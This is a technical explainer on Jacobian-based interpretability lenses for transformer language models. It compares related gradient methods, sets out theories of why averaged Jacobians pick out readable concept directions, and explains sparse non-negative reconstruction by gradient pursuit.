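A single Swish function, which multiplies its input $x$ by a factor that grows with $x$, illustrates the difference. At $x = 2$ the factor is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. Freezing the factor gives a slope of 0.881, and multiplying that by the input gives the correct output. The true slope is 1.09 because it includes the factor's growth, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18 instead of 1.76. But if $x$ rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the true slope predicts, whereas the frozen slope predicts 0.088. The detached Jacobian therefore reproduces the output but doesn't correctly predict the effect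 of changing the input. Golden notes that it is accurate only at the exact input for which it was computed.

An exact match also doesn't show that a map describes the computation, because infinitely many matrices turn any given non-zero vector into any other. The argument for Golden's map is that every frozen factor is a quantity the model actually computes. But the explanation still depends on which factors are frozen. With the attention pattern held constant, the map can show what the model copied from a token but not why it attended to that token.

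A few directions dominate these maps, and Golden decodes them into words. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Qwen 3 14B predicted "only". From about layer 25 of 40, the leading directions decoded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". Golden leaves out the early layers because their decoded tokens were unintelligible. In a pilot steering test, Golden computed the map for "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge.

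### The logit lens as the start of a series

A Taylor series approximates a function by its value at a base point, plus the slope times the distance from that point, plus terms for curvature. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, apply truncated series of this kind, which mathematicians call jets, to transformers. Write $D$ for the final normalisation and unembedding together, so that the model's logits are $D(h_L)$. Expanding around an earlier activation gives

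$$D(h_L) = D(h_\ell) + D'(h_\ell)(h_L - h_\ell) + \dots$$

The first term alone is the logit lens, a zeroth-order approximation. Keeping the second term gives a first-order lens. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 2.7B, from a model family on which the logit lens works poorly, and found first-order readouts more meaningful and closer to the model's output. But the second term contains $h_L$, which includes the output of every later layer. A first-order readout at layer 5 may show the right token because of computation at layer 30, so agreement with the model's output reveals little about what had been computed by layer 5. The Jacobian lens instead keeps $D$ unchanged and approximates the layers between $h_\ell$ and $h_L$ with a matrix.

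Chen and colleagues also use jets inside the network to separate the paths that information can take. Two blocks give four paths: straight to the output, through the first block, through the second, or through both. $L$ blocks give $2^L$. The output is exactly the sum of these paths in a purely linear network, but in a real transformer the expansion leaves a remainder. This remainder need not shrink as the order rises, because the user chooses the base points. They therefore present the method more as a way to rewrite a computation for inspection than as an approximation.

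Running a short path on every token in the vocabulary yields a table of word pairs without any text data. In OLMo 7B, the path through one early MLP promoted "-ing" endings for the current token, and removing that MLP lowered the logits for those endings.

### Averaging over one relation

The direct ancestor of the Jacobian lens averages over prompts, but only over prompts that express the same relation. In "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", the subject is Miles Davis, the relation is playing an instrument and the object is the trumpet. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, took the activation $s$ at the subject's last token and the final activation $o$ from which the model predicts the object. They approximated the step from one to the other by

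$$o \approx \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial o}{\partial s}\Big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\Big[o - \frac{\partial o}{\partial s}\,s\Big]$$

with averages over eight examples of the relation. The Jacobian lens has no counterpart to the constant $b$. The factor $\beta$ is a correction, because $W$ alone underestimated how much the output changes. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it was 2.25.

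The researchers tested 47 relations. For almost half of them, the map chose the same first token as GPT-J for over 60% of new subjects. It did badly on others, such as company CEOs, where no linear method got above 6% even though GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies. Inverting $W$ gives the change to the activation for Miles Davis that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". With settings chosen to make such edits work, how well the map predicted a relation had a correlation of 0.84 with how well it could edit that relation.

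Hernandez and colleagues then used the maps as an "attribute lens", which reads one chosen attribute from an activation. They gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence again. The true answer was the model's top prediction in 2% of cases, while the attribute lens, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54%.

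The Jacobian lens replaces the single relation with ordinary text and a wide range of output positions, and it drops the constant $b$. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested what $b$ contributes in Olmo 3 7B. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined $b$ from the "capital" relation with the $Ws$ term from the "largest city" relation. The combination named the capital for 12 countries, as many as the unmixed map did, while $b$ alone named none. The constant therefore seems to specify the relation, while $Ws$ supplies the information the model has available about the country. A Jacobian lens readout has only the second kind of term, so it can list "Paris" for France without indicating whether the model has it available as a capital, a large city or a place to visit.

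The constant matters less for relations between word forms. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that the mean Jacobian alone handles them nearly as well as the version with a constant.

Rohweder and colleagues also built an "entity lens", which lies between a relation map and the Jacobian lens. It averages Jacobians over entities of one type, such as countries, in the prompt "{} is known for". They measured how highly this lens ranked the model's answers for 28 relations that weren't used to build it. On Olmo 3 7B, these rankings correlated at 0.74 with how well a relation-specific map worked. This suggests that a relation looks linear largely when the subject's activation already holds the answer prominently. However, on two of the seven models tested, the plain logit lens, which uses no gradients, predicted the maps' success better than the entity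 lens did, so the gradient isn't always what makes the prediction work.

### Gradients of the training loss

The Backward Lens has a similar name but a different object. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, translate the gradients that training uses to update a model's weights. For a weight matrix $W$ and a text of $n$ tokens, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a sum of $n$ products:

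$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^\top \delta_i$$

The row vector $x_i$ is the input to the matrix at position $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the error signal that backpropagation returns there. Researchers can therefore read $n$ vectors, one per position, instead of thousands of neurons. Katz and colleagues computed the update that would make GPT-2 small complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris". For the second MLP matrix, the error signals decoded to "Paris" in most layers and to related words such as "Macron" in the others. They interpret the update as storing copies of the inputs in the first matrix, so that it responds to similar inputs again, and shifting the second matrix's output towards the target word.

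"Paris" appears there partly because of how the gradient is computed. At the top of the network, the error signal is a weighted sum of unembedding rows in which the target's row dominates, and the residual connections carry it down to every layer. The Backward Lens therefore describes what a training step would write into the weights, and gives no evidence that the model already represented "Paris". It also led to an editing method that adds the product of the last token's input and the target's row to one matrix, without a backward pass. On GPT-2 XL, this method rivalled established editing methods on the edited prompts, but generalised less well to paraphrases than one of them, ROME.

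### Gradients of sparse features

Researchers often label an SAE feature by applying the logit lens to its direction $v$. This captures only the direct effect on the output. Later layers also read the feature and write something in response, and Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, include these indirect effects:

$$\text{scores} = W_U \Big[\prod_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(I + J_k)\Big] v$$

Here $J_k$ is the Jacobian of what layer $k$ adds to the stream. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term per route. The term with only identity matrices is the logit lens, and the term with only $J_5$ is the route through layer 5 alone. The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians of this kind, but Lee and colleagues evaluate the product on a particular reference input. For one GPT-2 Small feature, the logit lens's top tokens included fragments such as "resil" and "stru", while Query Lens returned "forestry",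 "deforestation" and "WWF".

To test the method, they steered with each feature, recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's predictions, and measured what share of them each lens had listed in its top 25. On GPT-2 Small, Query Lens listed 15.2%, the logit lens 12.6% and the tuned lens 12.0%. On three newer models, Query Lens beat the logit lens by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points. Its advantage was greatest for features in early layers, which can affect the output through more later layers. Indirect effects therefore matter, but the gradient still misses most of the tokens that steering promotes, perhaps because steering is a large change and a gradient describes the effects of small ones.

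A second version runs back to the input and predicts which tokens activate a feature. Its gain over the logit lens was much larger than the first version's. It scored 39% on GPT-2 Small, while the better of two logit lens versions scored 12%.

### One prompt or many

| Method | Derivative of | With respect to | Prompts | Reproduces exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Logit, with normalisation frozen | Component outputs | One | The logit |
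| Attribution patching | Logit or another output score | Any activation | A pair | Nothing |
| IG-Lens | Token probability | Activations along a path | One | Change in probability |
| Detached Jacobian | Output vector, with nonlinear factors frozen | Input embeddings | One | Output vector |
| First-order jet lens | Logits, through the final step only | Activation entering that step | One | Nothing |
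| Relation Jacobian | Final activation | Subject's activation | Eight, one relation | Nothing |
| Backward Lens | Training loss | Weights | One | Weight gradient |
| Query Lens | Logits | SAE feature's activity | One | Nothing |
| Jacobian lens | Final activations, present and later | Activation at one layer | Up to 1,000, general text | Nothing |

A method that analyzes a single prompt is well suited to explaining why a model has just answered "Paris". It can identify the tokens and layers the answer depended on, and in some cases account for the whole logit. But the directions it finds are specific to that prompt. For eight tokens, the detached Jacobian of Llama 3.2 3B has about 75 million entries, and the method has to recompute all of them for the next sentence. You can't count how often "Paris" is active across a thousand texts if its direction is different in each one.

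Averaging gives every token one direction per layer, which researchers can look up, compare between texts and use as a dictionary. However, the averaged map isn't exact for any prompt and can give the wrong word in an unusual context. Researchers can combine the two approaches by finding a word with the averaged lens, then taking the gradient of the actual output on the same prompt and measuring the output's slope along the word's direction. This takes one backward pass.

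## Why should an averaged gradient pick out meaningful directions?

A Jacobian computed on one prompt gives the effect of a small change on that prompt, but the average of many Jacobians is not guaranteed to have such a clear meaning. Suppose half of all contexts stretch one direction by a factor of 9 and a second direction by a factor of 1, while the other half do the reverse. Every matrix has a dominant direction, but the average stretches both directions by 5, so it has none. Ostrow and colleagues prove more generally that matrices with the same steeply declining stretch factors can average to a matrix whose factors are all equal.

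A lens built from such an average nevertheless returned "spiders" for an animal that spins webs. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which partly conflict.

### Nudges and regressions

In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda compares the Jacobian with linear regression, which also produces a linear map from early activations to late ones. He counts the tuned lens as a form of regression. A regression on activations that contain "basketball" captures whatever the final activations usually contain, including related concepts that later layers compute. The map therefore mixes what an activation already contains with what usually follows from it.

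The Jacobian measures which tokens the model becomes more likely to output when its representation of a concept, such as basketball, grows infinitesimally stronger. Nanda argues that such a small change can't switch later nonlinear steps on or off, so it doesn't trigger the processing that a strong basketball representation would.

A made-up example shows the difference. Let $x$ measure how strongly an activation represents "France", and let later layers produce "Paris" from it through a threshold:

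$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le 1 \\ x - 1 & 1 < x < 2 \\ 1 & x \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

Suppose that $x$ is 0 in half of all texts and 3 in the other half. The regression line passes through $(0, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$, so its slope is 1/3 and it predicts "Paris" from "France". The derivative is zero at both points, so the average Jacobian does not predict "Paris". If residual connections also carry "France" itself to the final layer with a slope of 1, the Jacobian includes that effect. A Jacobian lens would return only "France", while the regression would return both words.

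This argument is limited because a single Jacobian does include some later processing. If a nonlinear step has a nonzero slope at its current input, it responds to even a small change. For example, after a request for an opposite, a small change towards "hot" can raise the score for "cold". Averaging over texts has to remove such effects.

It is also unclear why a concept's direction should be related to a word's logit. Nanda's best guess is that models use a concept like "basketball" in many ways, including to say the word. He also hypothesizes that the many circuits that read and write a concept need to agree on a direction during training, though it doesn't matter which one. Updates from individual prompts may each push towards a somewhat arbitrary direction, but if they all lean towards the word's output direction, that shared part accumulates and the rest cancels. The review doesn't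 test this hypothesis.

### When the average gradient is a regression

Yan and colleagues explain the lens in nearly the opposite way, by identifying a condition under which the average Jacobian is itself a regression. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the model's final activations at the current and later positions, as a function of the activation $h$. Among all linear maps with a constant, the one that predicts $f(h)$ with the smallest squared error has the slope matrix

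$$W^* = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Stein's lemma, a statistical result from 1981, implies that if $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = W^*$$

The proof uses integration by parts. In one dimension, with probability density $p$,

$$\int f'(x)\,p(x)\,dx = -\int f(x)\,p'(x)\,dx$$

provided that $f(x)\,p(x)$ vanishes at both ends. Since $p' = p \cdot (\log p)'$, the average slope equals $-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,(\log p)'(x)]$. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the derivative of $\log p$ is $-(x - \mu)/\sigma^2$, and the average slope becomes

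$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)(x-\mu)]}{\sigma^2}$$

The right-hand side is the covariance of $f(x)$ and $x$ divided by the variance of $x$, which is the regression slope. The same steps work in any number of dimensions.

The lemma undercuts Nanda's argument if activations are Gaussian. In the "France" example, if $x$ followed a Gaussian with the same mean and variance instead of taking two values, about 26% of texts would fall on the sloping part of $f$, so the average derivative would be 0.26. The regression slope would also be 0.26, so the Jacobian would predict "Paris" just as the regression does. With Gaussian activations, any advantage of the Jacobian lens over the tuned lens would have to come from something else, such as its inclusion of later positions.

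Yan and colleagues also derive what happens when the condition fails. They write the gradient of $\log p$ as its Gaussian form plus a remainder $r(h)$, and obtain

$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}f(h))\,r(h)^\top\big]$$

The gap is zero if the activations are Gaussian or if $f$ is linear. When $f$ is nonlinear, both maps also have a separate error, because no linear map can match $f$ exactly. On Qwen3-8B, both the gap and this error shrank as the source layer approached the target layer. Yan and colleagues propose that the larger errors in early layers explain why the lens fails there.

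Ostrow and colleagues reject the Gaussian assumption because transformer activations have heavy tails, and a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The correction could therefore be large, which would weaken the least-squares explanation, but Nanda's could still be right.

Guo, Li and Chen measured a similar gap for SAE features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026). For each feature, they compared two estimates of its effect on the log-probability of the correct answer: the slope of a regression on the feature's score, and the average gradient along the feature's direction. The typical gradient was 3% to 5% of the regression slope. When they steered the models by small amounts, the gradient predicted the effect almost exactly. When they ablated single features, the gradient predicted the sign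 of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and the regression did so in 17% to 35%.

The analysis splits the gap into parts. One part, called the Stein residual, would vanish if the activations were Gaussian. In the median case, it was between 58% and 92% of the regression slope. Another part arises because a regression on one score also picks up the effects of whatever varies with that score. If two coordinates are always equal and the output equals the second, a regression on the first gives a slope of 1, even though changing the first alone doesn't change the output.

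These figures support the distinction between regression and gradients, but they don't measure the gap for the Jacobian lens. Guo and colleagues analysed groups of at most 11 similar prompts, and so few points can't resemble a Gaussian in a space of thousands of dimensions. A regression on the whole activation would also avoid some of the errors of a regression on one score.

### A few position pairs dominate

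Yan and colleagues also examined which parts of a text contribute most to the average. They define the energy of a pair of positions as the squared size of its Jacobian. Total energy was highest in early layers, which have the most computation after them. Energy became more concentrated in a few pairs with depth, and this concentration motivated the filtered lens. A minority of pairs with large effects therefore dominates the average Jacobian, which may help to explain why a readable signal remains after averaging.

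Yan and colleagues plotted the strongest 400 pairs in each layer and found two patterns. Many pairs, mostly in later layers, linked a position to itself or a close neighbour. The researchers call these "short horizons" and associate them with predicting the next token. The other strong pairs clustered around particular positions, which either influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones. The researchers call these "sparse concepts".

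Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs helped the lens find intermediate concepts, as we would expect if the weak pairs are mostly noise. It also slightly improved next-token prediction. Counting back from the end of the network, the filtered lens's top prediction matched the true next token for an average of 1.00 consecutive layers, compared with 0.94 for the full lens.

That improvement is hard to reconcile with the least-squares explanation. If activations were Gaussian, the average over all pairs would give the best linear prediction of the average final activation. An average over a fifth of the pairs predicts something else but finds concepts more often, so predicting the average final activation well can't be the whole reason the lens works.

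Yan and colleagues tried to separate the two patterns but failed. They expected that removing same-position pairs would take away next-token prediction and leave the concepts. The run of correct guesses fell to 0.63 layers, but the lens also found fewer concepts on average. The team describes the work as still in progress.

### Coherent directions

Ostrow and colleagues explain the lens without assuming anything about the distribution of activations. They use Lyapunov theory, which studies how small disturbances to a system grow or die out. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ from one position to the position $\tau$ tokens later. Their version of the lens averages $K_{c,\tau}$ over lags from 1 to some maximum, and then over contexts. Because the lags start at 1, the average leaves out a disturbance's effect on its own position.

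How much does the averaged matrix $J$ stretch a direction $v$ of length 1? You can find out by averaging in stages. First take the average size of the response, ignoring which way it points. Then average the responses over lags within each context, which lets some of them cancel. Finally, average over contexts, which lets more cancel. The sizes at these stages define three quantities:

$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|$$

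$$\rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|\mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau} K_{c,\tau}v\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|\mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\|}$$

In the product of all three, each denominator cancels an earlier numerator:

$$\|Jv\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the effect points the same way at every later position, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is 1 if it points the same way in every context. Neither can exceed 1, because an average of vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths.

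Suppose a nudge changes one output by 4 and then 2 over the next two tokens in context A, and by 2 and then −4 in context B. The average size of these changes is 3. The changes average 3 in context A and −1 in context B. The average size of those two averages is 2, so the lag coherence is 2/3. The overall average is 1, so the context coherence is 1/2. Multiplying 3 by 2/3 and 1/2 gives 1, the stretch that remains in the averaged matrix.

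This partly resolves the original puzzle. Suppose each Jacobian combines a part shared by all contexts with a part specific to its own context. If the specific parts have little in common, they largely cancel in the average, which keeps the main directions of the shared part even though it resembles no individual Jacobian. A lens with several averages would lose less. The J++-lens in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses eight clusters of activations, so a direction with opposite effects in two clusters could survive in the averages for both.

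Whether opposite signs cancel in the average is also a design choice. *JLD* (2026), a method for measuring how different two images look, squares the responses before averaging them, which prevents cancellation. A lens that returns words has to keep the signs, because they distinguish raising a word's logit from lowering it.

The factorisation describes the main directions of $J$, while the lens uses one vector per token. The two are connected by the singular value decomposition, which writes $J$ as a list of input directions $v_i$, output directions $u_i$ and stretch factors $\sigma_i$. The J-lens vector of a token with unembedding row $w$ is then

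$$J^\top w = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\langle u_i, w\rangle\,v_i$$

Each J-lens vector is a mixture of input directions. A direction has a large weight if its effects remain after averaging and point towards the token.

None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a two-dimensional example. A nudge along the first direction has the same effect everywhere, but the effect of a nudge along the second changes sign across tokens and contexts, so the average keeps only the first. If activations have a variance of 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the direction that the lens keeps explains about 1% of the variance. If the two variances are swapped, it explains about 99%, even though the Jacobians are the same. A direction selected by averaging can therefore explain almost any share of the variance.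 The small share that Gurnee and colleagues report for the J-space is consistent with this argument, but the argument doesn't predict it.

### Tests of the coherence account

Experiments can show whether real models have directions with strong and consistent effects, but they can't test the factorisation itself, which is true of any set of matrices. Ostrow and colleagues fitted lenses to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B on 512 Wikipedia articles. They measured the three factors for each lens's top 50 directions on other kinds of text, including news, poems, contracts and recipes.

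All three factors declined steadily from the first direction to the last, and the lens's directions were more coherent than random ones in every model. Directions from three other methods showed much less order. One of these methods, principal component analysis, finds the directions of greatest variance. Its directions had surprisingly large effects, and on Qwen3 14B those effects matched the lens's in magnitude after the fifth direction. The lens selects for the product of the factors by construction, so the main finding is that the selection carries over to new kinds of text, which doesn't show that the directions mean anything.

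A synthetic task gave a stricter test, because the researchers could set each factor in advance. They used a hidden Markov model, a random process whose state an observer sees only part of the time. Its state was a position on each of three rings. At each step, a position either continued along its ring or jumped to a random place, and only about one token in five revealed the positions. Small two-layer transformers learned to predict the tokens about as well as the best possible predictor. The theory then implied how the lens should rank the three rings.

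| Factor | What differed between the rings | Values | Lens's ranking in the transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Chance of continuing without a random jump | 95%, 90%, 80% | As predicted in every run |
| Lag coherence | Steps per token around a ring of eight | 0, 2, 4 | As predicted in every run at the embedding, and in all but one after the first layer |
| Context coherence | How often a revealed position was correct, not flipped | 100%, 87.5%, 50% | As predicted, with more noise |

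Movement lowers lag coherence because an observation's effect rotates as the position moves around the ring. On a ring of eight, moving four steps per token puts the position on the opposite side each time, so the effects at successive tokens have opposite signs. In the context test, the preceding token indicated whether the next position would be flipped. The theoretical context coherence for the ring with 50% flips was zero, but the transformers' value was much higher. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards information that doesn't depend on context.

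The theory also predicted how persistent a stationary ring must be for the lens to rank it above a moving one. In the transformers, the two rings swapped ranks within about 0.07 of the predicted probability. This is good evidence that the three factors control what the lens ranks highly, though these networks are far simpler than a language model.

If plain averaging favours slow effects, a different weighting should favour fast ones. Ostrow and colleagues define a family of $\omega$-lenses, each tuned to a frequency $\omega$:

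$$J^{\omega} = \mathbb{E}_c\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{\tau=1}^{H} e^{-i\omega\tau}K_{c,\tau}$$

Here $H$ is the longest lag. Setting $\omega = 0$ gives the plain average. Setting $\omega = \pi$ flips the sign at every other token, so effects of 2, −2, 2 and −2 add up instead of cancelling. In one training run on the rings, each $\omega$-lens gave the most weight to the ring whose speed matched its frequency. The researchers suggest that higher frequencies could reveal syntax, which changes from word to word, but they didn't test this on a language model.

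### What the mathematics leaves open

In both the least-squares and coherence accounts, a minority of effects dominates the average and context-specific effects tend to disappear. But the same mathematics applies to a network with random weights, which also has a best linear fit and a most coherent direction. So neither account explains why the directions that remain after averaging in a trained model should correspond to concepts the model reasons with.

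It is also unclear where the information in the gradients comes from. Real activations occupy only a small part of the available space, called the activation manifold. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) splits each Jacobian into derivatives along this manifold and derivatives that point out of it. The model's behaviour on real activations determines the derivatives along the manifold, which describe how the output changes between neighbouring activations, but not the others, because no real activations lie in those directions. Mackey and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, two functions can agree on every real activation and still have different average Jacobians. In a small demonstration, they changed a lens's readout while barely affecting the model's outputs.

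If activations are sparse sums of concept directions, averaging the derivatives along the region gives, for each concept, a weighted average of the difference between the output with the concept present and the output with it removed. This difference includes whatever later layers compute from the concept, such as "Paris" from "France". Nanda wants a lens to exclude these later computations.

Mackey and colleagues found that on Qwen2.5 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, lenses built only from derivatives along the region were substantially worse at finding intermediate concepts, because those derivatives increasingly cancelled in the middle and late layers. Much of the signal came from derivatives that point out of the region, although the researchers had expected most of it to come from derivatives along the region. The result fits Nanda's view that gradients contain something a regression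 on real activations can't recover. However, it depends on estimating the region's directions accurately, which the researchers had verified only in a network with 16-dimensional activations.

Derivatives that the data don't determine could have been arbitrary, but in these models they were informative. Mackey and colleagues suspect the reason is that training favours simple functions, which would extend in a regular way beyond the activations the model produces, but they haven't tested this.

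## How is an activation rebuilt from a few token directions?

For a single activation, the J-lens scores and ranks every token in the vocabulary, which means tens of thousands of tokens. Researchers sometimes want only a few tokens whose directions combine to approximate the activation. Gurnee and colleagues find these by sparse non-negative reconstruction, which approximates a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a fixed collection, with no negative weights. Researchers in signal processing, where the technique comes from, call the collection a dictionary.

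### Why a ranking is not a decomposition

A token's score measures how far an activation points along that token's J-lens vector. If the vectors were perpendicular and had length 1, you could multiply each one by its score and add up the results to get the activation back. But a model has far more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors overlap, and a token can score highly because its vector resembles another token's.

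In a made-up layer with two dimensions and three tokens, the direction for "lemon" is $(1, 0)$, the direction for "orange" is $(0, 1)$ and the direction for "fruit" is $(0.8, 0.6)$. All three have length 1. An activation of $(1.6, 2.2)$ scores 1.6 for "lemon", 2.2 for "orange" and 2.6 for "fruit". Multiplying each direction by its score and adding the results gives $(3.68, 3.76)$, which is almost twice as long as the activation. The sum is too long because it counts the part of the activation along "fruit" twice, once under "fruit" and once under the other two words.

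Real vocabularies contain "spider", "Spider", "spiders" and often the same word in other languages. If these words' directions nearly coincide, they all score highly, and the top ten words may represent only one concept. Gurnee and colleagues therefore use the ranking to inspect readouts and the reconstruction to list active concepts. They find that the reconstruction's list is typically less redundant.

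### What the constraints buy and assume

Tropp and Wright (2009), in *Computational Methods for Sparse Solution of Linear Inverse Problems*, survey algorithms for the general task of approximating a target with a few signals from a fixed collection. For an activation $h$ and J-lens vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, the task is to find the coefficients $a_i$ that solve

$$\min_{a}\ \Big\|h-\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i v_i\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad a_i\ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \|a\|_0\le k$$

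where $\|a\|_0$ is the number of non-zero coefficients.

The limit $k$ keeps the list short enough to read and makes a good fit informative. The J-lens vectors at a layer typically span the whole space, so without any constraints they could rebuild every activation perfectly, in infinitely many ways. Using this limit means assuming that an activation contains only a few strong concepts with single-token names. If a model represented something through a hundred weak directions, a reconstruction with 25 words would miss most of it.

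The ban on negative coefficients lets you read each coefficient as how much of a word is present. It also prevents misleading cancellations. Suppose "spider" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and "spiders" has roughly $(0.995, 0.1)$. Ten times "spiders" minus 9.95 times "spider" gives $(0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to "spider". Without the ban, a reconstruction could use large coefficients on two spider words to describe something unrelated to spiders.

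The ban on negative coefficients assumes that a model marks a concept's absence by not writing its direction, rather than by writing the opposite direction. Models don't always work this way. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied SAEs, which also use non-negative coefficients, and focused on the features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many of these features came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so the SAE had used two dictionary entries to cover both ends of one line. In Gemma 2 2B, the combined activity of one such pair closely tracked how uncertain the model was about the next token. An SAE can learn the opposite direction as a separate feature, but the J-lens dictionary is fixed by the vocabulary, so it can represent that direction only if another token happens to point that way.

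### Gradient pursuit step by step

Trying every set of tokens to find the best one is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has about $10^{92}$ different sets of 25. Blumensath and Davies (2008) note in *Gradient Pursuits* that finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Practical methods produce a good solution, though not necessarily the best one. Many are greedy, which means they add one direction at a time without searching through combinations.

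Matching pursuit is the simplest greedy method. It picks the direction with the largest inner product with the target, uses that inner product as the coefficient, subtracts that multiple of the direction from the target, and repeats on the remainder. In the example, it picks "fruit" with a coefficient of 2.6. The activation has a squared length of 7.4, and this pick accounts for $2.6^2 = 6.76$ of it, or about 91%. The remainder is $(-0.48, 0.64)$.

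The inner product of "lemon" with the remainder is −0.48, down from its score of 1.6 in the readout, because 2.6 times "fruit" already contains more of the lemon direction than the activation does. "Orange" scores 0.64, so matching pursuit adds it with that coefficient and reaches 97%. It does not revise the coefficient for "fruit", though the best value has changed now that "orange" is available.

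Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by recomputing all the chosen coefficients after each pick, using an exact least-squares fit. In the example it finds 2 for "fruit" and 1 for "orange", which rebuild the activation exactly:

$$2\,(0.8, 0.6) + 1\,(0, 1) = (1.6, 2.2)$$

The exact fit takes more computation and memory. Blumensath and Davies designed gradient pursuit to approximate it at a cost closer to matching pursuit's. Their algorithm works as follows:

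1. Set all coefficients to zero, so that the remainder $r$ equals the target.
2. Compute the inner product $g_i$ of the remainder with every direction $v_i$.
3. Pick the direction whose inner product is largest in absolute size, and add it to the set $S$ of chosen directions.
4. Change every coefficient in $S$ by $\alpha g_i$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.
5. Recompute the remainder and return to step 2.

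The method is cheap because the inner products from step 2 are needed anyway to make the pick. Restricted to $S$, they also give the direction in which changing the coefficients reduces the error fastest. The best step size has a simple formula. Let $c = \sum_{i \in S} g_i v_i$ be the change in the reconstruction for a step of size 1. The squared error after a step of size $\alpha$ is

$$\|r - \alpha c\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2\alpha\langle r, c\rangle + \alpha^2\|c\|^2$$

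which is smallest at $\alpha = \langle r, c\rangle / \|c\|^2$.

A single gradient step doesn't usually reach the exact least-squares fit, so the remainder can still overlap with directions already in $S$. The algorithm may then pick one of those directions again, which corrects the coefficients again without adding a new direction. Blumensath and Davies allow this because the algorithm was worse at recovering the true directions when it had to pick a new one at every step.

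In the example, gradient pursuit's second step is no better than matching pursuit's, because the remainder is then perpendicular to "fruit" and the gradient step doesn't change the coefficient of "fruit". Further steps close the gap. The four-step figures below come from a version that doesn't allow negative coefficients.

| Method | Steps | "fruit" | "orange" | Squared length explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
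| Matching pursuit | 2 | 2.60 | 0.64 | 96.9% |
| Gradient pursuit | 2 | 2.60 | 0.64 | 96.9% |
| Gradient pursuit | 4 | 2.22 | 0.87 | 99.6% |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

Blumensath and Davies compared the methods on 1,000 random dictionaries, each with 256 directions in 128 dimensions. When they built a target from 12 of the directions, orthogonal matching pursuit recovered it in 12 steps, gradient pursuit needed slightly more, and matching pursuit needed nearly 100. When they built it from 64, no method could reliably identify the right directions, but gradient pursuit still approximated the target nearly as well as orthogonal matching pursuit.

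These tests were easier than the J-lens's task because the random dictionaries had two directions per dimension and few near-duplicates, while GPT-2's vocabulary has 31 tokens per dimension and many near-duplicates. J-lens vectors also differ in length, so step 3 favours tokens with long vectors unless you rescale the vectors.

### The non-negative version

The original algorithm allows coefficients of either sign. In the example, after picking "fruit" and "orange", it would pick "lemon" with a negative coefficient, because the remainder, $(-0.48, 0)$, points directly away from "lemon".

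Researchers had already adapted the algorithm to non-negative coefficients for SAEs, as Lewis Smith described in a 2024 collection of research notes from Google DeepMind. In this version, step 3 picks the largest inner product instead of the largest absolute value, and after step 4 the algorithm resets any negative coefficient to zero. Smith preferred gradient pursuit to orthogonal matching pursuit because it consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which run fast on GPUs. Blumensath and Davies prove that the signed algorithm's squared error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step, but their proof relies on allowing coefficients of either sign. The non-negative version can't add a new direction if every direction has a negative inner product with the remainder.

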